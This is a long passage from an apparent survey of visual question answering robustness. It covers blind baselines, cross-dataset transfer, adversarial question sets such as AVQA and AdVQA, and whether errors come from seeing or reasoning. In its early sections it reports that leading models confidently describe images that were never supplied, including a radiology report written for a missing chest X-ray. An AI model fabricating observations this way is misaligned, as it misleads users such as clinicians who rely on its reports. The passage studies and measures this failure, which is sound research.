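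Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, such as "What is the diagnosis?" with no useful description. Random choice would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the better response from a medical system, even though it lowers the score.

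When an image is missing, other models describe one instead of just guessing the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures they never supplied. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report stating that there was no acute abnormality.

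Asadi and colleagues also withheld the images from six established tests, three of them medical. Four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses, so it is less alarming than it sounds. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 75% with the picture and guesses at random without it keeps two thirds of its accuracy.

The paper also states that every model's score without the images was larger than its gain from adding them, but its counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't quite match this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions correctly (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points.

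The wording of the prompt also affects the blind score. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when it was given only the question. A designer who screens questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some that the model can answer without the image.

For a cleaner comparison, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23% to 26% of the questions in each of three tests. With images, GPT-5.1's score on the microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% or more expected from random choice among five or fewer options. This again suggests a selection effect, because the filter removed every question a model had answered correctly without the image, including those it had guessed by luck.

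### Open models and partly hidden pictures

On tests that ask directly about visible things, many models depend on the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models lost 34 to 61 points on ordinary reference questions when the image was removed, and that no sizeable group of questions could be answered from the text alone. This part of the test did not include the leading commercial models.

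*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three test sets, including POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture. Without the image, all seven fell to about chance level. But when 75% of the pieces that the models divide a picture into were discarded, accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for two models, and it didn't decline steadily for two larger ones. Removing the whole image can therefore make a model seem to rely closely on the picture when it needs only rough information about the scene.

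Lan and colleagues next painted over the object each question asked about. The models had answered "yes" for 93% to 99% of the objects in the original POPE pictures, and still did so for 67% to 94% after a black patch covered each object exactly. However, a model could reasonably answer "yes" to a question about a kettle if it saw a kettle-shaped patch on a stove. Replacing the object with something unrelated removes that clue, and six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

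When the answer options included "unknown" and there was no picture, six of the seven models never chose it and the other chose it 11% of the time. Two of the models chose it for about 80% of very noisy pictures, so they were able to use the option but rarely or never did when the picture was missing.

### Guesses, knowledge and remembered questions

A correct answer without the picture can come from a pattern in the test, from general knowledge or from having seen the question before. Asadi and colleagues provide the clearest example of a model using patterns. They trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had no X-rays to interpret, and it is unlikely to have memorised the test because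 its base model came out about nine months before the dataset.

By contrast, training on MMMU's text taught Qwen2-7B almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the images, and larger language models score higher under this condition. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge acquired in pretraining. That knowledge could include the test questions, which have long been public, and the experiment can't distinguish knowledge of the subject from memory of the questions.

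Changing the wrong options helps to distinguish recall from other cues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options in the 175 NEJM questions with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's blind score fell from 37.7% to 20%, which is chance level. If GPT-5 had memorised the correct diagnoses, it should still have been able to pick them out, perhaps more easily. The clue must have come from the original wrong options, perhaps because question writers choose alternatives that resemble the right answer. This doesn't rule out memorisation of the whole set of options. Naming the test in the instructions also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on two medical sets, which could reflect either memorised questions or learned patterns typical of them.

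These sources of blind success have different implications for brittleness. An answer based on a pattern will fail when the pattern changes. Knowing the capital of Nebraska is a real ability, though not the one the question was meant to test. If the model remembers a test item, its answer doesn't show whether it could have worked that answer out from the picture.

A correct blind answer also doesn't show that the model ignores the picture when it has one. A person can often name the colour of a banana with their eyes shut, but will still notice a green one. Swapping the image tests this more directly. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as reliance on learned links between images and answers, though they concede that the new images may have been harder.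 A model that ignored the images would give the same answer both times and be right at most once per question, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so on at least 35% of the questions it changed its answer correctly when the image changed.

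## Moving a trained model to other datasets, and training it on adversarial questions

Most of the tests so far either rearrange a familiar dataset or contain questions meant to make models fail. A simpler check is to train a model on one ordinary dataset and test it on another ordinary one. A model that has learned to answer questions about pictures in general should lose little accuracy.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

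In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) trained models on each of four datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets were VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz. People wrote the Visual Genome questions about a whole photograph or one region of it, and none is a yes/no question. VizWiz consists of photographs that blind people took and the questions they spoke aloud about them. About 21% of its questions require reading text, and 28% have no answer, usually because the photograph is blurred, dark or missing the object in question.

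The models were ViLBERT and ALBEF, each in two versions. The classifying version picks an answer from a fixed list of common training answers, while the generative version writes its answer piece by piece. The table gives the accuracy of generative ALBEF, which was pretrained on about 14 million images.

| Tested on | Trained on VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.09 | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
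| GQA | 50.10 | 64.24 | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | 44.55 | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | 47.14 |

All scores in a row come from the same test questions, so differences between them can't be due to one test being harder. Comparing scores on VQA v2 and AdVQA doesn't rule this out, because the questions differ.

Training on VQA v2 transferred best. ALBEF trained on VQA v2 scored only about five points lower on Visual Genome than ALBEF trained on Visual Genome itself. The equivalent gap was 14 points on GQA and 27 on VizWiz. Agrawal and colleagues describe the drops on VizWiz as the largest for every model. For ALBEF, this is true only of the average share of accuracy lost, which was more than two thirds on VizWiz. The largest single drop by that measure, about 80%, was on Visual Genome after training on VizWiz. The largest drops in points, about 41 each, were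 on GQA after training on Visual Genome or VizWiz.

They conclude that the models mostly learned the dataset they trained on rather than the task. That is a little strong for a model that keeps 88% of its accuracy on Visual Genome and 78% on GQA. A model's score on its own dataset is also an inflated baseline, because it includes habits that raise accuracy only on that dataset. For example, ViLBERT trained on VizWiz answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 64% of VizWiz questions and 65% of Visual Genome questions, though all the Visual Genome questions should have an answer.

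Missing answers explain part of the drops in accuracy. A classifying model trained on VQA v2 could score at most 43.6 on VizWiz, because its answer list lacks some of the correct answers. To correct for this, Agrawal and colleagues counted only questions whose answers were common in both training sets. Generative ALBEF trained on VQA v2 still scored 14 points lower on GQA and five lower on Visual Genome than when it was trained on those datasets, and the gap on VizWiz shrank only from 27 points to 24. Accuracy tended to fall more for answers that were rarer in the new training set, but the rank correlations for ALBEF were modest, between 0.13 and 0.55.

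The wording of questions also mattered. Questions about animals in GQA mostly use phrases such as "What kind of animal", while Visual Genome has questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?" When a ViLBERT model trained on GQA was tested on Visual Genome, its accuracy fell by 47 points on questions whose answer was "dog" and by 43 on those whose answer was "cat". The photographs changed too, so wording may not account for the whole drop. Another ViLBERT model, trained on Visual Genome, was asked whether a person cutting carrots was right-handed or left-handed and answered "woman", which was not one of the options.

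Agrawal and colleagues found that generative models usually lost less accuracy than classifying ones. On VQA-CP, for example, the generative version of ALBEF fell by 22.5 points and the classifying version by 25.1. But when the researchers counted only questions with shared answers, the generative version had the smaller loss in just 13 of 24 comparisons. Much of the generative models' advantage seems to come from being able to give answers that are not on a list.

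### Correct answers that earn nothing

All of these scores depend on matching the reference answer exactly. A model gets no credit for answering "kite" when the reference is "kites", or "table" when the reference is "on table". To measure how much this lowers the scores, Agrawal and colleagues had five people judge each of ViLBERT's answers to up to 10,000 questions per dataset. An answer counted as correct if at least four of the five accepted it.

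Accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points compared with exact matching. For most datasets, the gain was larger when the model had trained on a different dataset, because it had never learned the expected answer format. The scoring method can also change how models rank. Generative ViLBERT usually trailed the classifying version under exact matching, but it gained more from the new scoring and overtook that version on every test set.

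In a few cases the human judgement was lower, including for models trained and tested on VQA v2. Some reference answers were doubtful, such as "100" for the number of spots on an animal. The requirement that four of the five judges accept an answer is also strict. The judges split three to two on 32% of the questions, and those answers counted as wrong even when the majority accepted them.

When people judged the answers, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets narrowed but didn't close. Human judging would probably change the 2021 AdVQA scores less, because validators had already confirmed that the attacked model's answers were wrong, and the other models mostly chose from a list of short VQA v2 answers. Conversational models' scores could rise more with human judging.

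### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Several studies of image and text classifiers had found that models with better scores on familiar data also had better scores on other data. If this always held, researchers could keep improving VQA v2 scores and expect scores on other datasets to rise too. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

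Choosing the model with the higher accuracy on ordinary photographs can mean choosing the one that does worse on shifted photographs. Suppose 90% of cows in the ordinary photographs stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, while in the shifted photographs the proportions are reversed. A model that uses only the background scores 90% on the ordinary set and 10% on the shifted one. A model that recognises the animals with 80% accuracy scores 80% on both.

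Teney and colleagues tested whether this happens with real data using Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, varying the random seed and the training time. They also trained thousands of versions with an extra penalty that pushes each one to rely on different features. Shifted accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy up to a point, then fell as ordinary accuracy continued to rise.

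They found inverse relationships of varying strength on four of five other datasets. They think earlier studies missed the pattern by comparing too narrow a range of models. When they kept only models trained for the same length of time and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own results.

The evidence for VQA is mixed. Pretraining on captioned images usually raised ALBEF's accuracy on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and on others. But on VQA-CP, the random-picture penalty raised accuracy on the shifted test and lowered it on held-out questions, although this method gained by exploiting a known reversal in answer frequencies between training and test.

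Models' scores on VQA v2 and AdVQA show almost no relationship, positive or negative. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, MMBT, which was not pretrained on paired images and text, scored 58.00 on VQA v2 and 26.70 on AdVQA. UNITER-Large beat it by more than 15 points on VQA v2 but by only a quarter of a point on AdVQA. Teney and colleagues associate a flat pattern like this with a shift so severe that nothing learned in training transfers. Keeping only questions that a strong model got wrong would also bring the scores closer together.

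These results make it hard to decide which saved version of a model to test. The version with the best ordinary accuracy may not be the one that handles unfamiliar data best, and choosing by accuracy on the shifted test repeats the mistake that inflated VQA-CP scores. A separate validation set with a different shift avoids both problems, but only if that shift resembles the one that matters.

### Changed images in 2026

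Recent audits alter the images but keep the questions the same. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of change to images, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in total. They tested 11 open vision-language models, nine of them in the main comparison, on multiple-choice questions from MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU.

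Most mild changes to the images did little harm. On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of them, depending on the model, lowered the score by no more than one point. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing that leaves artefacts and from elastic warping. How bad an image looks to a person was a poor predictor of the loss. A strong reduction in brightness lowered the score by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

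Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 other changes did at full strength, and inverting the colours lowered it by about ten points. Some answers marked wrong may be right, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original questions and expected answers. A cup at the top of a picture is at the bottom after the flip, and a red bus turns cyan when the colours are inverted.

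They also compare each loss with the benefit a model gets from pictures in the first place:

relative loss = (accuracy with clean image − accuracy with changed image) / (accuracy with clean image − accuracy without image)

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 90.2 on MMBench with clean images and 42.0 without any, so images add 48.2 points. Its largest drop, 30.2 points, is about 63% of that. On MMMU-Pro, images add only 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's score, and its largest drop is 7.4. A small drop there doesn't mean the model is robust, because images add so little to its score. With only 532 MMMU-Pro questions, differences of a point or two may also be due to chance.

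Jia and colleagues, who made the test with misleading printed words, also generated pictures of animals in odd situations, from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". Across classification, image segmentation and VQA, performance fell most on these pictures. But a search program had chosen the prompts because a classifier failed on the resulting pictures, so this selection explains part of the drop here too.

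### Training on AVQA

If models fail on adversarial questions only because they were never trained on any, training on such questions should fix the problem. Li and colleagues tested this by adding one round of AVQA at a time to the usual training data from VQA v2 and Visual Genome. The scores are for UNITER-Base.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | All AVQA | VQA v2 |
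|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 17.91 | 18.55 | 20.17 | 18.81 | 72.70 |
| With round 1 | 22.94 | 17.36 | 20.61 | 20.47 | 72.98 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 24.76 | 23.86 | 18.73 | 22.62 | 72.75 |
| With all rounds | 24.93 | 23.92 | 23.27 | 24.10 | 72.66 |

Training on all three rounds together raised the AVQA score by 5.3 points without harming accuracy on VQA v2. People scored 78.15, so training closed about 9% of the gap between the model and people. Other models gained between 3.1 points (BUTD) and 6.4 points (VILLA-Base).

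Each round of training data helped mainly on its own test questions. Training on the first round even lowered the score on the second. The second round contains questions that models trained on the first had already got wrong, so their scores on it had to be low and don't show a failure to generalise. The effect of later data on earlier tests is a fairer measure. Second-round training data raised the first-round score by 1.8 points, but third-round data added less than 0.2 points to either earlier test, so the benefit of more questions was shrinking quickly.

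Some of the gain came from better use of the images. With the usual training data, UNITER-Base scored about the same on the first round with and without images. After training on all rounds, it scored 24.93 with images and 19.75 without. But on the third round, images still added only half a point, so most of the improvement there could have come from learning which answers AVQA questions tend to have.

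Training on AVQA also brought small improvements on most of the robustness tests described earlier. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on reworded questions and by 0.6 and 1.4 points on two sets of logically combined questions. On VQA-Introspect, which links a reasoning question to simpler questions about what is visible, the share of cases with both parts right rose from 56.80% to 57.93%. Errors after the removal of a counted object fell from 39.97% to 38.40%, while the removal of an irrelevant object changed about 8.4% of answers both before and after. (Li and colleagues seem to have swapped the names of these two tests, because the older result they quote for one belongs to the other.)

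None of these experiments included a control model trained on the same number of ordinary questions about the same new images, so some of the gains may come from more data and more varied images rather than from collecting the questions adversarially.

### Training on AdVQA

AdVQA has no training set, so Sheng and colleagues trained two models further on its validation questions. VisualBERT's test score rose from 28.70 to 33.10 and ViLBERT's from 27.36 to 32.85. These gains are about as large as those from AVQA, although the validation set has only 5,123 questions and AVQA's training set has 142,100.

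This quick gain may come from the models adjusting to the answers that are common in AdVQA. Always answering "no" would have raised each model's yes/no score by nearly seven points and its total score by about 1.2. Sheng and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that VQA v2 and AdVQA follow different distributions. If that difference were the main difficulty, though, the scores should have risen much further.

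### Training with small disturbances

Instead of training on adversarial questions, VILLA adds small disturbances during training to the numbers that represent the words and image regions. It chooses disturbances that make the model's task harder and trains the model to answer correctly despite them.

This helped slightly on AVQA. VILLA-Base was less than a point ahead of UNITER-Base with the usual training data, and two points ahead, at 26.08, after training on AVQA. On AdVQA, VILLA did no better than UNITER. Li and colleagues point out that such disturbances hardly change which kinds of question or object appear in the training data. For example, a model that has seen few questions about small print gets no new ones this way.

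Jia and colleagues found a similar limit in image classifiers. Versions of CLIP trained to resist tiny pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP on unusual photographs and on objects with misleading labels attached. Resistance to tiny pixel changes therefore gives little assurance that a model can handle other kinds of change.

### A randomised study in text question answering

A study of text question answering includes the control group that the visual studies lack. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write questions normally or to try to fool a model. The model was BERT for some workers and ELECTRA, another language model, for others, and they earned a bonus each time they fooled it. All workers drew from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions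 about each passage they saw. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets for each attacked model. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model, the second a random sample of all the questions the same group wrote, and the third ordinary questions. All three had the same number of questions about each passage, so size and topic could not explain any difference in results. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers RoBERTa gave after training on each of the three sets built for BERT.

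| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample of attempts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the adversarial test in the first row and on DROP, whose makers had also kept only questions that fooled a model. Ordinary questions worked better on the other four sets. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. The differences shrank when they mixed each training set with 23,100 existing questions.

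Models trained on the random sample usually did better than models trained only on questions that had fooled BERT. Keeping only a model's failures therefore usually made the training data worse, just as it narrows what a test covers. One reason may be that workers avoid the kinds of questions the model answers well. Each validation set had 1,130 questions, of which 148 started with "when" in the ordinary set but only 50 in the set that had fooled BERT. A model trained on questions like those in the second set gets little practice with dates.

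AdVQA's large share of number questions is a similar distortion, so a training set collected in the same way would probably overrepresent counting. The harm that Kaushik and colleagues measured also has a rough parallel in AVQA. UNITER-Base scored nearly 13 points lower on VQA v2 after training on AVQA alone than after the usual training. That comparison is much less controlled, because the two training sets also differ in size and photographs.

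Effect sizes measured on text are a poor guide to those for VQA. A text model receives every word of the passage, but a VQA model may not detect the small object that a question is about, and training on more questions may not fix that. The lesson about method applies better to VQA. Researchers need to compare adversarial data with the same amount of ordinary data, and test on sets that were not collected adversarially, before they attribute a gain to adversarial collection.

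Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, so their study doesn't show whether the benefits build up as the attacked model improves. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) tests this, again in text. Over many small rounds, workers write statements about a fixed set of passages, either without a model, against an unchanging model, or against one that the researchers keep updating. Limiting the passages makes it practical to simulate years of data collection. AVQA also updated its models, but it had only three rounds and no group working without a model, so its shrinking gains don't show how a longer effort would turn out.

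### What the small gains imply

On VQA-CP, BUTD scored 26 points higher on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as its training data than on the shifted test. Training on 142,100 AVQA questions raised AVQA scores by only about five points. The gain should have been comparable to the VQA-CP difference if unfamiliar answer patterns were also the main cause of the low AVQA scores. The biases the models learned from VQA v2 therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

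The fixed answer list isn't the obstacle either, since always choosing the best answer from it would score about 79 on AVQA. Another possible obstacle is the separate program that describes image regions for UNITER and LXMERT. If it misses a small sign, training on questions can't recover the words on it. But ClipBERT learns from the raw image and gained only 3.2 points from the AVQA data, so replacing that program wasn't enough.

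The training experiments can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The models may have lacked abilities that the questions demand, or the new training data may have contained too few examples of each ability to teach it. A model that can't read the number on a player's shirt, or that reads two numbers correctly but can't add them, will gain little from another thousand questions about shirts. PaliGemma later scored about 50 on AdVQA without adversarial training, which fits both explanations because it had a different design and far more pretraining data.

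## Whether the errors lie in reasoning or in seeing, reading and counting

Even after training on AVQA's own questions, UNITER-Base scored 54 points below people. We have to look at its wrong answers to find out why, because the score doesn't separate errors of reasoning from other errors. In the pizza question from earlier, a model would lose the same points for miscounting the slices as for counting them correctly and comparing the two counts wrongly, though only the second is an error of reasoning.

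A small calculation shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Suppose a question requires a model to recognise two facts, each with probability p, and then to combine them correctly with probability r. Leaving lucky guesses aside, its accuracy is

p² × r

On a question that requires two facts, a model that sees each fact correctly with probability 0.8 and always reasons correctly scores 0.8², or 64%. A model that sees perfectly but combines the facts correctly only 64% of the time gets the same score. If the question requires four facts, the first model's score drops to 0.8⁴, or 41%, even though its reasoning is still flawless. Questions with many steps are therefore hard for models that see poorly as well as for models that reason poorly.

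### What workers asked to fool the models

Li and colleagues labeled 300 random AVQA questions from each round by hand. A question could have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the question involves | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 23.3% | 30.0% | 35.3% | 29.6% |
| Reading text | 10.7% | 22.7% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Position | 14.7% | 12.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
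| Relations between objects | 8.3% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 21.4% |
| Common sense | 17.3% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Other reasoning | 0.7% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Colour, shape or texture | 9.7% | 12.7% | 11.7% | 11.3% |
| Actions | 4.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| Small objects | 13.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Partly hidden objects | 14.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Abstract objects, as in paintings | 6.3% | 15.3% | 6.0% | 9.2% |

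One common-sense question is whether water pictured with mountains all around it is more likely to be a lake or an ocean. "Other reasoning" covers comparisons, such as which of two people is taller, and logical words such as "not".

Li and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with many types of question, especially counting and reasoning. But reasoning does not stand out in their averages, where the four rows from position to other reasoning add up to 59% and the five rows about visual recognition add up to 60%.

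They also report that reasoning questions became much more common after the first round. Part of that increase comes from questions being given more labels, an average of 1.2 in the first round and more than 1.8 in the other two. As a share of all labels, relations still rose from 7% to 15%, while common sense stayed at about 14% and counting at about 19%. The extra labels probably reflect a real change in the questions. In the first round, workers mostly asked about the number of ordinary, clearly visible objects. Later they asked about small or half-hidden objects and identified them by their position and relation to other things.

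The labels record which skills a question requires, not which one the model got wrong. If a worker asks how many people behind the fence are wearing hats, the question involves counting, a relation and partly hidden objects. A model that answers "2" instead of "3" may have missed a hat, misjudged who was behind the fence or miscounted. The workers' habits also affect the figures, since a worker who finds that counting questions fool the model has a reason to keep asking them.

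Counting is hard to classify as either seeing or reasoning. It requires finding every object, deciding which ones fit the description and keeping a tally without counting anything twice. Li and colleagues note that it could be considered a kind of numerical reasoning, but they treat it as a separate category because it is so common.

### Text and unfamiliar answers in AdVQA

AdVQA's most frequent questions are about counts and about written things such as signs, times and brands. Sheng and colleagues ran a text detector on the validation photographs to estimate how many questions depend on reading. The answer appeared among the detected words for 15.4% of the questions.

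They allowed a difference of one character to make up for the detector's mistakes. That is sensible for a word like "samsung", but an answer of "2" also differs by one character from a detected "7", so some matches may be accidental. On the other hand, the count leaves out text that the detector missed and questions that require reading something other than the answer, such as two price tags to say which item is cheaper.

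Of the models compared, only M4C received the text detected in the image as input, and it had the highest AdVQA score, 33.52. VisualBERT was the best of the models without that text, at 28.70. About half of M4C's lead over VisualBERT comes from number questions and most of the rest from "other" questions, when each question type is weighted by its share of the test. That makes sense if many of the numbers are printed on shirts, clocks and signs. It also means that the share of number questions in AdVQA, 42%, overstates how much of the test is counting.

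Sheng and colleagues also tested a version of M4C trained only on two datasets of questions about text in images. It scored 32.89 on VQA v2, less than half of VisualBERT's 70.37, but 28.86 on AdVQA, slightly more than VisualBERT. Training on questions about text therefore helped about as much on AdVQA as VisualBERT's training on VQA v2 did. This version of M4C probably benefited from how AdVQA's questions were selected, because they had fooled a model trained on VQA v2, and a model with different training makes different errors.

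Better reading would not come close to solving AdVQA. M4C, which receives the words detected in each image, still scores 58 points below people and less than five points above VisualBERT. The two models also differ in design, so even that small lead may not all come from the text. A cleaner test would compare M4C with a copy that never receives the detected words.

Unfamiliar answers are another source of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues report that 50.9% of the answers in AdVQA never occur in the VQA v2 training set, and infer that models need to "understand and reason about rare concepts". The 50.9% is most likely a share of distinct answers rather than of questions, since they also report that a standard list of VQA v2 answers covers 77.2% of the validation questions.

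An answer can also be new without naming a rare concept. The word "pub" on a sign was missing from the answer list, but a model that can spell out three letters can give that answer without knowing what a pub is. For answers like this, the problem is reading and the format of the output. With a rare animal or tool, the problem can be a lack of knowledge, because the model may see the object clearly and still have no name for it.

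### The "reasoning gap"

Most of the causes that Sheng and colleagues list for their "reasoning gap" are problems of visual perception, knowledge or bias. Weak multimodal understanding is the closest to reasoning, but they do not measure it separately.

The comparisons between models give evidence against several other explanations. A lack of pretraining is unlikely to explain the gap, because UniT, which had no pretraining on paired images and text, did about as well as the pretrained models. There is also evidence against a limited answer list, weak language processing and a lack of training with small disturbances. But none of the comparisons separates errors in reasoning from errors in seeing. If all the models see small objects equally badly, they will all score equally badly, whatever their ability to reason.

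"Reasoning gap" is therefore best read as a name for the whole difference in accuracy between models and people on AdVQA. The name may mislead readers into thinking that the models recognised what was in the pictures but couldn't draw the right conclusion. AdVQA can't show that, because it would take an experiment that improves only a model's visual perception.

### A model with perfect sight

An experiment in *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them to?* comes close to this. Kervadec and colleagues gave a smaller model with a design like LXMERT's GQA's own list of objects in place of the photograph. They could test it only on the validation questions, because GQA's makers never released the object lists for the test pictures.

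They then narrowed the definition of a rare answer step by step. Under the strictest definition, the ordinary models scored about 30 points below their overall accuracy. The score of the model with perfect sight hardly changed. Unlike LXMERT, that model also did not become more likely to give a common answer when a rare one was correct.

Both models trained on questions with the same skewed answers, so the model with perfect visual input could also have learned that roses are usually red. That pattern was apparently of little use to it, because its input included the colour of each rose. This is good evidence that a model falls back on common answers when it can't make out the picture, and that skewed training answers alone aren't enough to produce the habit.

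The object list, however, gives the model the correct name for every object and attribute, so it removes errors of naming as well as errors of seeing. GQA's questions and answers come from the same lists. If a question asks the colour of a rose and the answer is "red", the list already contains that word, and the model only has to find the right entry. The experiment therefore leaves little to reason about on many questions.

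In a follow-up from the same year, *How Transferable Are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec and colleagues initialised LXMERT with the trained weights of the model with perfect sight, which raised LXMERT's accuracy on rare answers. The model with perfect sight had never processed a photograph, so its weights could not have transferred any skill at recognising things in pictures. They probably transferred a way of matching the words of a question to objects and their attributes. If so, LXMERT was weak on rare answers partly because of poor sight and partly because it had learned less about how to use what it saw. Unreliable input during training may have caused the second problem by making common answers a safer guess.

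### Asking about the facts behind an answer

Another approach is to check whether a model knows the facts that an answer depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues built VQA-Introspect for this purpose in 2020, linking main questions to simpler ones about those facts. In an invented example, the main question is whether a street is safe to cross, and the simpler one is whether the pedestrian light is green.

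There are four possible results, and they suggest different things about the model.

| | Simple question right | Simple question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | The answer may rest on the right fact | The answer probably comes from a shortcut or another clue |
| Main question wrong | The model had the fact but misused it, or lacked a different one | Poor sight is enough to explain the error |

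Failures of reasoning should appear in the lower left cell, but a model may end up there for other reasons. For example, it might detect the green light but miss a car that has not stopped.

UNITER-Base got both questions right 56.80% of the time, compared with 50.05% for the best earlier model that Li and colleagues cite. Better perception or better reasoning could produce this gain. In the other 43% of cases, the model got one or both questions wrong. Without separate figures for each of those outcomes, we can't tell from the score whether it mostly lacked the facts or mostly misused them.

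### Moving the objects in a simple scene

With photographs, it can be unclear what a model could see. *Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) avoided much of this uncertainty by using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with a few spheres, cubes and cylinders. A typical question asks for the size of the cube to the left of the brown object behind the red ball. People answer about 92.6% of CLEVR questions correctly, and several models score higher.

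The test is a game between the model and an attacking program. The attacker receives the question and a description of the scene, and may move the objects but not add, remove or alter them. Each new scene must pass two automatic checks. One recomputes the correct answer and rejects the scene if that answer has changed. The other rejects scenes that break CLEVR's own rules, for example by hiding an object almost completely or placing two objects too close together. The attacker then receives only the model's answer. It scores 1 point for changing a correct answer and 0.1 for changing a wrong one, and it loses points for failed attempts and invalid scenes.

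Mouselinos and colleagues trained separate attackers on random groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows accuracy on scenes that another program rearranged at random, with up to 5,000 tries per question.

| Model | Ordinary scenes | Attacked, groups of 10 | Attacked, groups of 1,000 | Random rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 71.6 |
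| RN | 93.2 | 80.5 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 84.3 | 94.1 | 96.7 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Model given the scene description | 96.8 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

A model that had fully learned what "left of" means should give the same answer when the objects move, as long as the correct answer doesn't change. All seven models failed this test on some arrangements. In the worst group of ten questions, MDETR's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%.

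Mouselinos and colleagues ran the random rearrangements on questions for which their attacker had already found a scene that fooled the model, and even thousands of random tries barely lowered the scores. The failures are real but very rare, and it takes a trained attacker to find them. As with AdVQA, the low scores come from a search for failures, so they give little indication of how often a model fails on scenes that weren't arranged to fool it.

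The last row best separates errors of seeing from errors of reasoning, because that model receives the size, shape, material, colour and position of every object as data and so can't misjudge a picture. It still loses more than seven points in groups of ten. Some of this loss may come from imprecision, since the attacker tended to push the objects close together, where a small error in handling two coordinates can reverse left and right. A person reading the same coordinates might also make this mistake despite understanding the question.

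To find the source of the errors in models that use pictures, Mouselinos and colleagues examined which parts of a scene each model relied on. MDETR, which marks the objects it finds, identified them all correctly in the scenes they examined but still gave the wrong answer, so they attribute its errors to reasoning. TbD solves a question in visible steps. Its steps were the same before and after the attack until the last one, when its attention spread to objects irrelevant to the answer. For FiLM, they could not tell whether the errors came from seeing or reasoning. They also ran an independent object detector on the scenes, and it found the same objects with the same properties before and after each attack. This suggests that the scenes were not unusually hard to see, but it doesn't prove that FiLM or SAN identified the objects correctly.

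People were largely unaffected. In a small survey with 20 pairs of scenes, when the answer had stayed the same, people recognized this in 91% of cases. All of these scenes had fooled a model. When an altered scene did change the answer, people noticed in 95% of cases.

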